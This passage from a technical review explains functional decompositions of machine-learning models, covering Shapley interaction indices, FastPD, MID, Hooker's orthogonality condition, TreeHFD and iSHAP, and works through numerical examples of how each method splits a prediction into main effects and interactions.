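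Liu and colleagues replace the shortcut with an algorithm called FastPD. It first passes a background sample, usually the training data, through each tree. For every leaf and every subset of the features on its path, it stores which rows would reach the leaf if the splits on that subset were ignored. To compute v(S) for an instance, it finds the leaves whose conditions on S the instance meets, multiplies each leaf's value by the stored share of rows that meet the other conditions, and adds up the products. This gives the same result as substituting the instance's values for the features in S into every background row, but the work grows with the number of background rows plus the number of explained instances, not their product.

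In a test with seven features, 8,000 background rows and 8,000 instances, FastPD took 1.26 seconds. The two compared methods whose running time grows with the product of background rows and instances took about five minutes and almost four hours.

The shortcut often changes the results on real data. Liu and colleagues trained boosted trees on 96 benchmark datasets and compared the average size of the most important components. The shortcut differed from FastPD by more than 30% in 33 datasets. Running FastPD with only 100 background rows produced differences that large in 9 datasets, and using 50 rows produced them in 18.

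The R package glex implements this decomposition. According to the changelog of its developers, PlantedML, early versions weighted the leaves by the path-dependent shortcut, and FastPD has been the default since version 0.4.1. The current version, documented in *Package 'glex'* (Wright, Meyer and colleagues, 2026), decomposes boosted trees, random forests and random planted forests, a kind of forest whose trees are low-dimensional by design. It also computes SHAP values from the components and can plot how a single prediction builds up from the constant, with a bar for each component.

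For other kinds of model, Liu and colleagues suggest training a tree ensemble to imitate the model and decomposing that instead, though they warn that this adds an approximation error. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (2026) similarly fits trees to the value function for a single prediction, then computes the interactions exactly from those trees. For models that are already trees, *Quadrature-TreeSHAP* (2026) offers a faster way to compute Shapley interactions of any order.

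### Starting from one prediction

Bordt and von Luxburg approach the same components through a sequence of explanations. The first gives one number to each feature, the second adds a number for each pair, the third for each triple, and so on until every subset of the d features has its own. They call the numbers in the nth explanation the n-Shapley values. In every explanation, the numbers and the constant sum to the prediction.

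The building block is the Shapley interaction index. For two features i and j, it measures how much the presence of one changes the contribution of the other:

v(L ∪ {i,j}) − v(L ∪ {i}) − v(L ∪ {j}) + v(L),

averaged over the sets L of other features with weights like those in the Shapley value. In terms of components, the index of a pair equals its own interaction, plus half of every three-way interaction that contains the pair, plus a third of every four-way interaction, and so on. The index of a single feature is its Shapley value.

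These indices cannot simply be added together, because the Shapley values already contain the interactions that the pair indices measure. Moving from stage 1 to stage 2 therefore subtracts half of each pair's index from the value of each of its two features. Later stages work the same way. Stage n adds a term for each set of n features, equal to that set's index, and corrects the term of each smaller set S inside it by adding the larger set's index times the Bernoulli number B_(n−|S|). The Bernoulli numbers, starting from B_0, are 1, −1/2, 1/6, 0, −1/30 and so on. They are the multiples that keep the total equal to the prediction.

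For example, suppose a model takes three independent fair coin flips and returns 1 if all three are heads and 0 otherwise. At three heads, the constant and the seven other components each equal 1/8. Each coin's Shapley value is its own component plus half of each of its two pairwise interactions and a third of the three-way interaction, or 7/24. At stage 2, each pair gets 1/8 + 1/16 = 3/16, and each coin drops to 7/24 − 3/16 = 5/48. At stage 3, each coin, each pair and the triple gets only its own component, 1/8.

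Bordt and von Luxburg prove that, in general, the d-Shapley values are the components f_S of a decomposition they call the Shapley-GAM. A generalized additive model (GAM) is a sum of functions of single features, but they also use the term for sums that include interactions. The order of a GAM is the number of features in its largest interaction.

They also prove the one-to-one match between value functions and decompositions that Gevaert and Saeys state for removal rules, so anyone who computes Shapley values has implicitly chosen a complete decomposition. But models with quite different components can share the same n-Shapley values when n is smaller than d. For example, each coin's Shapley value for the AND of two coins at (1,1) is ⅜. A purely additive model that gives each coin a main effect of ⅜ at that point would have the same Shapley values there.

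### Other ways to share out what is left

Researchers have proposed several ways for an explanation that stops below the highest order to distribute the higher-order interactions among the terms it keeps. *InstaSHAP* (2025) traces the Shapley interaction index to Grabisch and Roubens, who in 1999 dropped the requirement that the values add up to the total. *Faith-Shap* (2022) treats the lack of this property as a critical flaw in explanations that go beyond single features. The later indices all restore it.

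Suppose an explanation stops at pairs and the model contains a three-way interaction of size 1. The formulas in Bordt and von Luxburg's appendix imply the following shares. The Shapley value, which stops at single features, is included for comparison.

| Explanation | Share of each feature | Share of each pair | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 1/3 | – | 1 |
| Shapley interaction index | 1/3 | 1/2 | 5/2 |
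| 2-Shapley values | −1/6 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Faith-Shap, order 2 | −1/6 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Shapley-Taylor, order 2 | 0 | 1/3 | 1 |

The 2-Shapley values are the same as the SHAP interaction values in common software. They overstate the pairwise effects and compensate by lowering the single-feature entries, so a positive three-way interaction can make a feature's own entry negative. It is then wrong to read that entry as the feature's main effect.

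Shapley-Taylor values of order k leave every term with fewer than k features unchanged and divide the terms with more than k features among the sets of size k. With order 2, their entries for single features are therefore the true main effects. Faith-Shap and the 2-Shapley values give each pair the same share of a three-way interaction, but the shares of a four-way interaction differ: 3/10 per pair under Faith-Shap and 1/3 under the 2-Shapley values.

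*SHAP-IQ* (2023) sets out the axioms behind these indices side by side. Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap both satisfy linearity and symmetry, assign nothing to an irrelevant feature, and sum to the correct total. Shapley-Taylor also fixes how interactions must be distributed, while Faith-Shap requires the index to be the best fit of a certain kind to the value function. These axioms alone cannot settle which index describes a model best, a question that disappears only when no higher-order interactions are left to distribute.

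### When a short explanation is exact

If a model has no interactions among more than n features, stopping at stage n is enough. Bordt and von Luxburg prove that the n-Shapley values and the Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap indices of order n then all equal the components. For n = 1, the ordinary Shapley values of a model without interactions are its main effects, even when those effects are nonlinear.

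The proof has two steps. First, in all three indices, the number for a set S is f_S plus multiples of components with more than n features. Second, those larger components are zero. The model can be written as a sum of pieces that each use at most n features, so for each piece, any set of more than n features contains some feature i that the piece does not use. Restoring i does not change the expected value of that piece, so its terms cancel in pairs in the inclusion-exclusion formula.

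The second step works for the marginal rule even when the features are dependent, but for the conditional rule it requires independence. Bordt and von Luxburg show this with f = x1 + x2, where both features are normal with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation ρ. Given x1, the expected value of x2 is ρ·x1, so the conditional main effects are (1 + ρ)·x1 and (1 + ρ)·x2. These sum to (1 + ρ)·(x1 + x2), so the decomposition needs an interaction of −ρ·(x1 + x2) to recover the model's output, although the model has no interaction. With ρ = 0.3, the conditional Shapley value of x1 at x1 = 0 and x2 = 1 is −0.15, whereas the marginal rule gives 0.

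They also tested the result on a GAM without interactions, fitted to 2016 census data from California to predict whether a person's commute takes longer than 20 minutes. SHAP values from a standard approximation algorithm lay almost exactly on the model's own curve for the feature they plotted.

Whether a model has interactions also depends on which output one decomposes. *Functional Decomposition and Shapley Interactions for Interpreting Survival Models* (Langbein, Baniecki et al., 2026) studies models that predict how long patients survive. In the classic Cox model, the logarithm of the risk is a sum of main effects. The risk itself is the product of the exponentials of those effects, so its decomposition contains interactions. So does the decomposition of the predicted probability of survival. For boosted-tree classifiers, the glex package decomposes the log-odds, so its components do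 not add up to the predicted probability.

### Two uses of the full list

Hiabu and colleagues trained boosted trees on bike-sharing data. The main effect of the hour peaks at commuting times, and the main effect of temperature is positive. The working-day indicator interacts with the hour: on working days, the model predicts more rentals in the morning and fewer at night and around noon. The indicator has no main effect, so a partial dependence plot would suggest that the model ignores it. A three-way component shows that temperature and hour interact more strongly on days off. The indicator can therefore contribute a lot to the prediction for a particular hour, and the list of terms shows which features it interacts with.

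The second use is to remove a protected feature, such as sex, after training. If S contains only that feature, then under marginal identification, averaging over it leaves exactly the components that do not involve it. The analyst can therefore remove the feature by deleting every component that involves it.

A simulation of salaries tested this. Men worked 40 hours a week on average and women 30. Everyone earned one unit per hour, and men earned an extra 20 units regardless of hours. The expected salary gap was therefore 30 units, 10 of which came from the difference in hours. The trained model reproduced it with a median gap of 29.79. Retraining without sex left the gap at 29.79, because the new model could use hours as a proxy for sex. Deleting the components that involve sex from the original model reduced the gap to 10.57, close to the 10 units explained by hours.

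On the adult dataset, which records whether people in the United States earn more than $50,000 a year, the differences were smaller. The median gap between men's and women's predictions was 0.13 for the full model, 0.07 after retraining and 0.05 after deletion.

The interpretation depends on the causal assumption that sex affects both hours and salary and that nothing else links them. This holds by construction in the simulation, but nobody knows whether it holds in the adult data. The method also treats the part of the gap that runs through working hours as fair, a judgement that the decomposition cannot justify. Sex and hours are correlated, and the paper's boosted-tree algorithm used the path-dependent shortcut. The simulated result was still close to the right answer, but the adult data have no known answer to compare with.

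### How much interaction trained models contain

The length of the list depends on the model. Bordt and von Luxburg measured this with the average order of a model's components, weighting each component by its absolute size. On four datasets with at most ten features, they compared a GAM without interactions, boosted trees, a random forest and a k-nearest-neighbour classifier, which assigns an input the most common class among the training examples most similar to it.

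The amount of interaction varied widely, and models with more of it were not reliably more accurate. On the harder datasets, at least one model with interactions was usually slightly more accurate than the GAM. The nearest-neighbour classifier, however, tended to be less accurate than the GAM while showing very high orders of interaction. It is also easy to explain by showing the neighbours that voted. A long list of components may therefore mean only that sums of feature effects are a poor way to describe a model, and does not prove that the model is hard to understand.

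*Shapley Value Approximation Based on k-Additive Games* (2025) cites Bordt and von Luxburg's work as evidence that higher-order interactions barely exist in explanations of single predictions. This is hard to reconcile with their results. For the one random forest prediction they show in detail, they conclude that the model relies on very high-order interactions.

Shallow models can be much simpler. PlantedML's *Global explanations for tree-based models* uses boosted trees of depth three that predict the fuel economy of cars in miles per gallon. Over the six cars explained, the main effect of horsepower has an average size of 1.60, while the largest interaction has an average size of only 0.11.

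### Estimating the higher terms

Each component is estimated from averages over a finite sample, so it has a sampling error. Bordt and von Luxburg studied this error with a checkerboard function. The function divides the range of each of k features into equal, numbered intervals and adds up the numbers of the intervals that contain the input's values. It returns 0 if the sum is even and 1 if it is odd. With independent uniform features, the only component besides the constant is the interaction of all k features.

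They embedded this function among ten features and estimated all the components, using between 100 and 1,000,000 samples for each value of v. Small samples produced lower-order effects that do not exist. For k = 3, these effects disappeared as the sample grew, and the estimate of the three-way interaction became precise. For k = 7, the estimates showed that a seven-way interaction was present, but no reasonable sample size gave its value precisely.

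This difficulty is expected from the inclusion-exclusion formula, which combines 8 values of v for a three-way component and 128 for a seven-way component. Nearly all of these values have some error. If the errors are independent and of similar size, the error of the three-way component is about √8 ≈ 2.8 times that of a single average, and the error of the seven-way component is about √128 ≈ 11.3 times that of a single average.

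The nearest-neighbour classifier for commuting times shows the same pattern on real data. The table gives two of its components for one person, estimated with three sample sizes, the last of which is the entire dataset.

| Component | 500 samples | 5,000 samples | 133,549 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest main effect | 0.2357 | 0.2478 | 0.2505 |
| One four-way interaction | 0.0045 | −0.0030 | −0.0049 |

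Even with the smallest sample, the estimate of the main effect is roughly right, but the estimate of the four-way interaction has the wrong sign. Each such term hardly matters individually, but ten features have 210 four-way interactions, so their errors can add up to effects that look real in a summary plot. Fourth- and fifth-order effects appeared with 500 samples and partly disappeared with 5,000.

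The number of model queries rises just as quickly. With ten features and 5,000 samples, decomposing one prediction takes 1,024 × 5,000, or about five million, queries. With twenty features it would take over five billion. Bordt and von Luxburg evaluated every subset in this way, after cutting one of their datasets from twenty features to ten. FastPD avoids most of this computation for trees of moderate depth. Its averages are exact for the background sample it is given, but they still depend on that sample.

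### Is a complete local account a global one?

Hiabu and colleagues claim that a local interpretation is also global if it explicitly considers all interactions. The d-Shapley values meet their definition of a global explanation because the value for a feature set S is f_S(x_S), which does not depend on the values of the other features.

Bordt and von Luxburg plotted each person's attribution for age against that person's age, using a nearest-neighbour classifier of income. The Shapley values form a cloud because people of the same age differ in other features. The cloud narrows when interactions of up to two and then four features have their own terms. Once all interactions among the ten features have their own terms, it becomes a single curve, the main effect of age.

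But that curve was drawn from many people's explanations. One person's explanation gives one point on it, and her complete list contains 2^d numbers, not 2^d functions. The claim is therefore true of the method applied across the input space, but not of the list for one instance. The switching function and its gradual counterpart had identical lists at the same x but behaved differently nearby.

Bordt and von Luxburg similarly say that Shapley values depend on the coordinates of x but not on its neighbourhood. Suppose the features are continuous and someone alters the model within a tiny distance of x but leaves f(x) unchanged. To compute v(S), the analyst replaces the missing features with values from the data, and the resulting inputs rarely land that close to x. The averages, the Shapley values and every component value at x therefore stay nearly the same, but the slope at x could now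 be anything. A user who wants to know the slope can query the model at x and at a point next to it, without computing any components.

Even users who want to know how a prediction came to differ from the average will rarely read a thousand terms. One option is to treat interacting features as a single group, and another is to keep only the low-order terms. Liu and colleagues recommend dropping all terms above pairs and reporting the average discrepancy from the full model. The discrepancy for a single instance may be far from that average, so the current version of glex reports it for each instance, as a remainder equal to the sum of the dropped terms. As PlantedML notes, glex also omits SHAP values when terms have been dropped, because the values would no longer add up to the prediction.

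## Fitting a few low-order terms and measuring what they miss

Removing all terms that involve more than two features from a complete decomposition gives a short explanation, but not always an accurate one. The alternative is to fit the low-order terms so that their sum is as close to the model as possible, then report the remaining error. Both approaches give the same terms when the features are independent, but the terms can differ greatly when the features are dependent.

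In the earlier example, two coins match on 90% of tosses and the model is x1 AND x2. The marginal rule gives a constant of 0.45 and main effects of 0.05 for heads and −0.45 for tails. Least squares gives the same constant, but main effects of 0.25 for heads and −0.25 for tails.

| Toss | Share of tosses | Output | Sum under the marginal rule | Sum under least squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1) | 45% | 1 | 0.55 | 0.95 |
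| (1,0) or (0,1) | 10% | 0 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| (0,0) | 45% | 0 | −0.45 | −0.05 |

The mean squared error is 74% of the model's variance under the marginal rule and 9% under least squares. The least-squares sum is much more accurate on the common tosses but less accurate on the rare ones.

### Maximum Interpretation Decomposition

Iwasawa and Matsumori turned this kind of fit into a general method in 2025 and called it Maximum Interpretation Decomposition (MID). Asashiba, Kozuma and Iwasawa (2025), in *midr*, describe the R package that computes it. The analyst picks a maximum order m, usually 1 or 2. Among all sums F_m of components with at most m features each, MID takes the one with the smallest uninterpreted variation ratio:

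U = E[(f(X) − F_m(X))²] / Var(f(X)).

U is the mean squared error as a share of the model's variance, so 1 − U is the R² of the fit. For the coins with m = 1, U is 0.0225/0.2475, or 1/11. The averages run over inputs that occur in the data, so the fit needs only the model's predictions on the data rows.

Minimising U determines the sum of the components but not the individual components, because part of a main effect could be moved into an interaction without changing the sum. MID therefore requires each component to average zero given the values of any smaller subset of its features. This puts whatever a feature can account for alone into its main effect.

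Duplicated features also make the decomposition ambiguous. If x1 and x2 are always equal and the model returns x1, then a·x1 + (1 − a)·x2 is a perfect fit for every a. MID chooses the fit that minimises the sum of the components' mean squares. Here that sum is proportional to a² + (1 − a)², which is smallest at a = 1/2, so the two features share the effect equally.

The software puts each continuous feature on a grid, which turns the task into one constrained least-squares problem. With 16 features and all 120 pairs, the problem had 3,400 unknowns. Solving it for 10,000 rows took about 55 seconds with the method that guarantees a unique solution.

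Asashiba and colleagues tried the package on simulated data with ten independent features and only one pairwise interaction. They trained a small neural network on 2,000 rows, then fitted ten main effects and 45 interactions to its predictions. U was 0.0012 on those rows and 0.0053 on 2,000 new ones, so the fitted terms somewhat overfit the training predictions. The square root of U is easier to interpret because it gives the typical error as a fraction of the standard deviation of the model's output. That error is about 7% when U is 0.0053 and 32% when U is 0.1, which is an R² of 0.9.

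### Additive neural networks as the fitted sum

*Achieving interpretable machine learning by functional decomposition of black-box models* (Schmid, 2026) presents a related method that Schmid developed with Köhler, Rügamer and others. They fit a sum of small neural networks, one per component, to the black box's predictions. They then adjust the components, starting from the highest order, until the sum of each order's components is uncorrelated with the sum of all lower-order components. The model's variance therefore splits by order, and Schmid calls the combined share of main effects and pairwise interactions the degree of interpretability. For a random forest that predicts the ecological health of streams around Chesapeake Bay, main effects alone account for 90.8% of the variance.

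The condition restricts only the total of the terms at each order. For example, adding a function of x1 to the interaction of x1 and x2 and subtracting it from the interaction of x1 and x3 leaves every total unchanged. The share for each order is still meaningful, but determining the value of a single interaction at an instance requires another rule, such as MID's.

Enouen and Liu's *InstaSHAP* trains an additive model whose components give Shapley values. Each training step draws an instance and a random feature set S, then compares v(S), under the conditional rule, with the sum of the components whose features all lie in S. An ordinary additive model is trained to match only the full prediction. The extra comparisons separate main effects from interactions, so the Shapley values can be computed from the components in a single pass through the model.

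Enouen and Liu also propose checking SHAP by training an additive model on the same task and comparing its accuracy with the black box's. If the additive model is as accurate, they consider SHAP values generally trustworthy for that dataset. On photographs of 200 bird species, an image network reached 65.0% accuracy, while an additive model that scores each image patch separately reached 33.2%. Using blocks of three by three patches raised this only to 46.8%. On bike rentals, main effects left 17.4% of the variance unexplained. Adding low-order interactions cut this to 6.2%, slightly better than the neural network's 6.6%.

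Failing this check is more informative than passing it. Two equally accurate models can give the same person different predictions, so it is safer to fit the additive model to the black box's own predictions, as Enouen and Liu also suggest. When features are correlated, even a perfect fit does not rule out interactions in the conditional decomposition, as one of Enouen and Liu's theorems implies. For example, Bordt and von Luxburg's function x1 + x2, with correlated features, passes the check even though its conditional decomposition contains an interaction.

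### What goes wrong when features are dependent

The marginal rule queries the model on inputs that never occur, where the model's behaviour may be arbitrary. Asashiba and colleagues demonstrated this with two features that range from about 0 to 1 but rarely differ by more than 0.15. The outcome was x1 + x2² plus noise. They trained neural networks in 50 trials, using a dataset of 200 observations. The networks they plotted matched the true function where x1 and x2 were nearly equal and differed from it elsewhere. A partial dependence plot for x1 uses predictions for pairs such as x1 = 0 and x2 = 1, and the plots strayed from the true effect. The MID main effects stayed close to it in every trial.

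The drawback of this stability is that two networks that agree on all realistic inputs get the same MID, however much they differ elsewhere. A user therefore cannot learn from the fit what the model would do if x1 changed and x2 stayed the same.

The conditional rule keeps inputs within the data distribution but gives credit to features that the model never uses. Suppose the model returns x1, the first of the two matching coins. If the second coin, x2, is heads, the expected output is 0.9 instead of 0.5, so x2 has a main effect of 0.4. Its Shapley value at (1,1) is 0.2. *Tree Ensemble Explainability through the Hoeffding Functional Decomposition and TreeHFD Algorithm* (Bénard, 2025) gives a larger example, sin(2π·x1) + x1·x2 + x3·x4, with six normal features whose pairwise correlations are all ½. The formula doesn't include x5 or x6, but under the conditional rule x5 still has a main effect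 of about ½(x5² − 1), and every possible set of features has a non-zero component.

### Hooker's condition

Unless the analyst first divides the input space into regions where the features are nearly independent, some compromise is necessary. Hooker proposed one in 2007. It takes its averages over the real distribution, as the conditional rule does, but gives nothing to unused features. For every component f_S and every smaller set T inside S, it requires

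E[f_S(X_S) · g(X_T)] = 0 for every function g of the features in T.

A component must not contain anything that a smaller subset of its own features could predict. This condition is the hierarchical orthogonality mentioned earlier, and MID's centring rule also imposes it on the low-order terms. Two main effects may still be correlated, so the variances of the components no longer add up to the variance of the model.

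At (1,1), the three rules split the AND of the matching coins as follows.

| Rule | Constant | Main effect of x1 | Main effect of x2 | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| Conditional | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | −0.35 |
| Hooker | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.05 |

With only two features, Hooker's main effects are the least-squares ones, and his interaction is the error of that fit. The interaction is 0.05 when the coins match and −0.45 when they differ. If the first coin is heads, the interaction's average over the second is 0.9 × 0.05 − 0.1 × 0.45 = 0, as the condition requires. For any two binary features, this balancing makes the size of the interaction inversely proportional to the probability of the combination of values, so main effects alone are least accurate for rare combinations.

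Hooker's main effects also mix the model's behavior with dependence between the inputs. In Bénard's example, x3 enters the function only through x3·x4, and its marginal main effect is flat. Under Hooker's condition, its main effect is a U-shaped curve, 0.4·(x3² − 1), because x4 tends to have the same sign as x3, so their product tends to be large when x3 is far from zero. This curve describes the expected output correctly, but it would mislead a user who wants to know what happens if x3 changes while x4 stays fixed, since the slope is then x4.

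### Computing the components

When features are dependent, Hooker's components all constrain one another, so the inclusion-exclusion formula does not give them and an analyst has to solve for them jointly. Lengerich and colleagues' algorithm does this for trees, but it needs the input distribution, which is rarely known.

Bénard's TreeHFD needs only a sample of data. It works on one tree at a time and collects every threshold at which the tree splits a feature. These thresholds divide the input space into a grid, and each component takes one value per grid cell. Least squares finds the values that come closest to reproducing the tree's output and satisfying Hooker's condition, averaged over cells. Summing the results over all trees gives the ensemble's components. The main theorems assume that the features fill a box and that their joint density lies between two positive constants. The running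 time grows linearly with the number of rows but exponentially with tree depth.

On nine public datasets, the main effects and pairwise interactions from TreeHFD missed between 0.1% and 3% of the variance of a boosted-tree model's output. TreeHFD's components also vary much less between neighbouring inputs than TreeSHAP's. In a model of Californian house prices, the interaction of longitude and latitude accounts for 4% of the variance under TreeHFD and 16% under TreeSHAP, because TreeSHAP leaves part of the main effects in the interaction. A small reconstruction error does not show that the model itself is good. On the nutrition dataset, TreeHFD reproduced the boosted trees' output with an error of 3%, although the trees had an accuracy of only 20%.

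For categorical features, *Exact Functional ANOVA Decomposition for Categorical Inputs Models* gives a closed form. Its building blocks assign +1, −1 or 0 to each combination of categories, divided by the probability of that combination. For the two coins, the interaction block is 1/0.45 when they match and −1/0.05 when they differ. When the first coin lands heads, the probability-weighted sum of the two values is 0.45/0.45 − 0.05/0.05 = 0. The division cancels the probabilities, so the sum is zero whatever the dependence between the features. Multiplying this block by 0.0225 gives the interaction found above. In general, the multipliers come from solving a linear system.

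The result is unique if every combination of categories can occur. Otherwise several decompositions are valid, and the algorithm adds blocks in a fixed order, lowest orders first, skipping any that earlier blocks make redundant. This choice can matter a lot to users. In one test, the model was the sign of x1 − x2 + 0.5·x3, and x3 always equaled x2. The decomposition contained no term for x3, although changing x3 alone can change the output. MID's tie-breaking rule would have shared the effect between x2 and x3.

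*Generalized Functional ANOVA* (May 2026) extends the same idea to continuous features. Its building blocks are products of polynomials divided by the joint density of the features involved. The paper proves that each component is a unique combination of its own blocks, under TreeHFD's assumption about the density. The estimator needs only queries to the model. It estimates the densities of single features and pairs, keeps blocks up to a chosen order and polynomial degree, and fits their multipliers by least squares. This took at most about 11 seconds on the six datasets tested.

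The table compares the reconstruction figures. For *Generalized Functional ANOVA*, it includes only boosted trees and ordinary neural networks, leaving out models that are additive by design.

| Source | Models explained | Highest order | Share of variance missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asashiba and colleagues | Neural network, simulated data | 2 | 0.5% |
| Schmid | Random forest, stream health | 1 | 9.2% |
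| Bénard | Boosted trees, nine datasets | 2 | 0.1–3% |
| *Generalized Functional ANOVA* | Models of three datasets | 1 | 6–14% |
| *Generalized Functional ANOVA* | Models of four datasets | 2 | 1–15% |
| *Exact Functional ANOVA Decomposition for Categorical Inputs Models* | Models of five datasets | 1 | about 0–99.7% |

The last row has by far the widest range. Main effects reproduce a classifier of edible and poisonous mushrooms almost perfectly, but they miss 55% of the variance for the board game Connect-4, 64% for the video game Dota 2 and 99.7% for poker hands, whose value depends on how the cards combine. Low-order terms therefore suffice for many ordinary tabular datasets, but not for every model.

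The missing share also includes error from the estimator, not only higher-order interactions. For boosted trees trained on the Californian house prices, *Generalized Functional ANOVA* misses 14% of the variance at order two and TreeHFD misses 1%. The two papers trained their trees with different settings, but a gap this large suggests that much of the 14% comes from the estimator. *Generalized Functional ANOVA* names both causes and adds that recovering all of the variance is not desirable, because methods that do so, such as SHAP, produce noisy curves. That is reasonable for seeing the general shape of an effect, but for a single prediction the noise is part of what the model computed.

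### What an average score says about one instance

The error at one instance can be far larger than the average, as with Sobol′'s product of eight factors. If all the error falls on a share q of the inputs, the typical error on those inputs is √(U/q) standard deviations of the model's output. For example, if R² is 0.99, so that U = 0.01, and q = 0.001, the typical error is about 3.2 standard deviations.

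This can happen even when the fit includes every pair. In a variant of the switching function, f = x1 + x2, except that f = x3 + x4 when x5 and x6 are both above 0.8. The features are again independent and uniform on [−1, 1], so the exception applies to 1% of inputs. The best sum of main effects and pairs has U = 0.016, or an R² of 0.984, but 81% of its squared error falls on that 1%. The table fixes x1 = 0.7, x2 = 0.8, x3 = −0.9 and x4 = −0.6 and varies x5 and x6.

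| Features above 0.8 | Share of inputs | Output | Fitted sum | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither x5 nor x6 | 81% | 1.5 | 1.53 | −0.03 |
| One of them | 18% | 1.5 | 1.23 | 0.27 |
| Both | 1% | −1.5 | 0.93 | −2.43 |

The last column is the instance residual, f(x) minus the fitted sum. Computing it takes one query to the model, and it works well as a warning here. A residual of −2.43 beside an output of −1.5 is enough reason not to rely on the listed terms. In the complete decomposition, this residual is the sum of four three-way interactions, each involving x5, x6 and one other feature, but none of them can be identified from the residual alone. With an estimated fit, the residual would also contain estimation error.

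A small residual does not prove that an explanation is correct either. When x5 and x6 are above 0.8 and x1 = 0.7, x2 = 0.2, x3 = 0.4 and x4 = 0.5, both rules and the fitted sum give 0.9, so the residual is zero. Yet the fitted sum is 0.81·(x1 + x2) + 0.19·(x3 + x4), while the model uses only x3 and x4.

The residual is useful only if the user can see it. For the poker model, *Exact Functional ANOVA Decomposition for Categorical Inputs Models* divides it equally among the ten features so that the Shapley values add up to the prediction. Each feature's value then includes a tenth of the residual, which the decomposition could not attribute to anything, and a reader cannot separate that share from the rest of the value.

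## Grouping the features that interact in one prediction

When a fit includes no interactions larger than pairs, the larger ones end up in a residual that belongs to no particular feature. An explanation can also stay short by grouping features that interact and giving each group one joint value. *Succinct Interaction-Aware Explanations* (Xu, Cüppers and Vreeken, 2024) introduces iSHAP, a method that chooses these groups separately for each prediction.

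### An objective for one prediction

Shift the model so that its average output is zero. A partition puts every feature into exactly one group, and each group S_i has a value v(S_i), the expected output when only the features in that group keep their values. iSHAP looks for the partition with the lowest

(f(x) − Σ v(S_i))² + λ · Σ |S_i|(|S_i| − 1)/2,

where both sums run over the groups. The first term is the squared difference between the prediction and the sum of the group values. The second charges λ for every pair of features that share a group, so a group of three costs 3λ and a group of ten costs 45λ. Without this charge, a single group of all the features would always be optimal, because its value is f(x) itself.

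Since v(S_i) includes every component within its group, the difference in the first term is the sum of all interactions that span more than one group. Merging two groups helps only if it brings that sum close enough to zero to outweigh the added penalty.

In their synthetic tests, Xu and colleagues set λ to 0.005. With that value, if only one interaction crosses groups, merging its two features is worthwhile when the interaction is larger than √0.005 ≈ 0.07. λ has to suit the scale of the output, because an effect of 0.07 is big for a probability but negligible for a count of bike rentals.

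### Testing pairs and searching for groups

There are 115,975 ways to partition ten features, and the number grows faster than exponentially. iSHAP narrows the search by first testing every pair of features for an interaction.

The test draws background rows and flips a coin for each feature in each row. On heads, it overwrites the row's value with the instance's value. It then runs the model on these mixed inputs. For features i and j, the outputs fall into four sets, depending on whether the input has the instance's values for both features, only i, only j, or neither. If the two features do not interact, the mean outputs should satisfy

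mean(both) − mean(only j) = mean(only i) − mean(neither),

and a t-test checks whether the outputs contradict this. One batch of mixed inputs serves all the pairs.

Each pair of features with a significant interaction gets an edge in an interaction graph, and features may share a group only if a path connects them. The exact version of iSHAP scores every partition that meets this rule. The greedy version starts with each feature in its own group, repeatedly makes the merge that lowers the objective most, and stops when no merge lowers it. iSHAP then treats each group as one player and computes Shapley values among the groups. These Shapley values add up to the prediction even when the values v(S_i) do not.

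Because every other feature has an even chance of keeping its value, the test measures a pair's own interaction plus half of each three-way interaction that contains the pair, a quarter of each four-way one, and so on. These terms can cancel, as they do for x1·x2·(1 + 2·x3) at x1 = x2 = 1 and x3 = −1 when the features are independent and average zero. The interaction of x1 and x2 is 1 and the three-way interaction is −2, so the test gives 1 − 1 = 0 and iSHAP draws no edge between x1 and x2. Both still have an edge to x3, so all three can still share a group. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that iSHAP wrongly separates two interacting features if their tested effect is zero and no path connects them.

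The test can also detect interactions that don't exist. The algorithm applies the significance level, 1% in the synthetic tests, to each pair of features separately. With 100 features there are 4,950 pairs, so a model with no interactions would get about 50 false edges. The penalty λ then has to keep the features joined by these edges in separate groups.

### The assumption behind the search

Three theorems support this procedure. By the first, the best partition never groups two features together if they can be separated additively, meaning that the value of every set containing both is the sum of two parts with one of the features in each. Splitting such a group would leave the sum unchanged and lower the penalty. By the second, two features with a non-zero average interaction cannot be separated additively. By the third, if x1 cannot be separated from x2 in this way, nor x2 from x3, then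 x1 cannot be separated from x3 either, which is why the procedure considers paths as well as edges.

The last two theorems assume that if v(A ∪ B) = v(A) + v(B), then the same additivity holds for every subset of A combined with every subset of B. Xu and colleagues justify this for models that are the sum of a function of A and a function of B. In other models, the values of A and B can add up at one instance by coincidence.

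### A group chosen by coincidence

This happens with the switching function at the instance used earlier, where x1 = 0.4, x2 = 0.2, x3 = 0.8, x4 = −0.6 and x6 = −0.5. The output is x1 + x2 = 0.6, so the prediction depends on x1, x2 and the switch x6. The table gives the scores of four partitions. Each feature outside the listed group is in a group by itself, and x5 always contributes zero.

| Group | Sum of group values | Squared error | Pairs charged | Objective at λ = 0.005 |
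|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.4 − 0.3 + 0 = 0.4 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.04 |
| {1,6} | 0.4 + 0.1 + 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.6 | 0 | 1 | 0.005 |
| {1,2,6} | 0.6 + 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.7 | 0.01 | 3 | 0.025 |
| {1,2,3,4,6} | 0.6 | 0 | 10 | 0.05 |

The group {1,6} beats the active group {1,2,6} for every λ, because it has a smaller error and fewer pairs. For any positive λ below 0.04 it is the best of all partitions, and the greedy search finds it in one step. The interaction test also allows this group, along with all the others in the table, because with enough samples it correctly draws an edge from x6 to each of x1, x2, x3 and x4.

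{1,6} comes out best because the interactions it leaves out happen to cancel. The interactions of x6 with x2, x3 and x4 are 0.1, −0.4 and 0.3, which sum to zero. The subset assumption fails here too. The values of {1,6} and {2,3,4} add up to the value of the whole set, but the separate values of x2 and x6, 0.1 and 0, don't add up to their joint value of 0.2.

The result is sensitive to x4, even though the model's output does not depend on x4 at this instance and stays at 0.6 when x4 changes. At x4 = −0.4, the best partition with λ = 0.005 groups x2 with x6 instead, and at x4 = −0.2 it has no groups. The active group {1,2,6} matches the output exactly only if the average effects of x3 and x4 cancel, because those effects remain in the sum.

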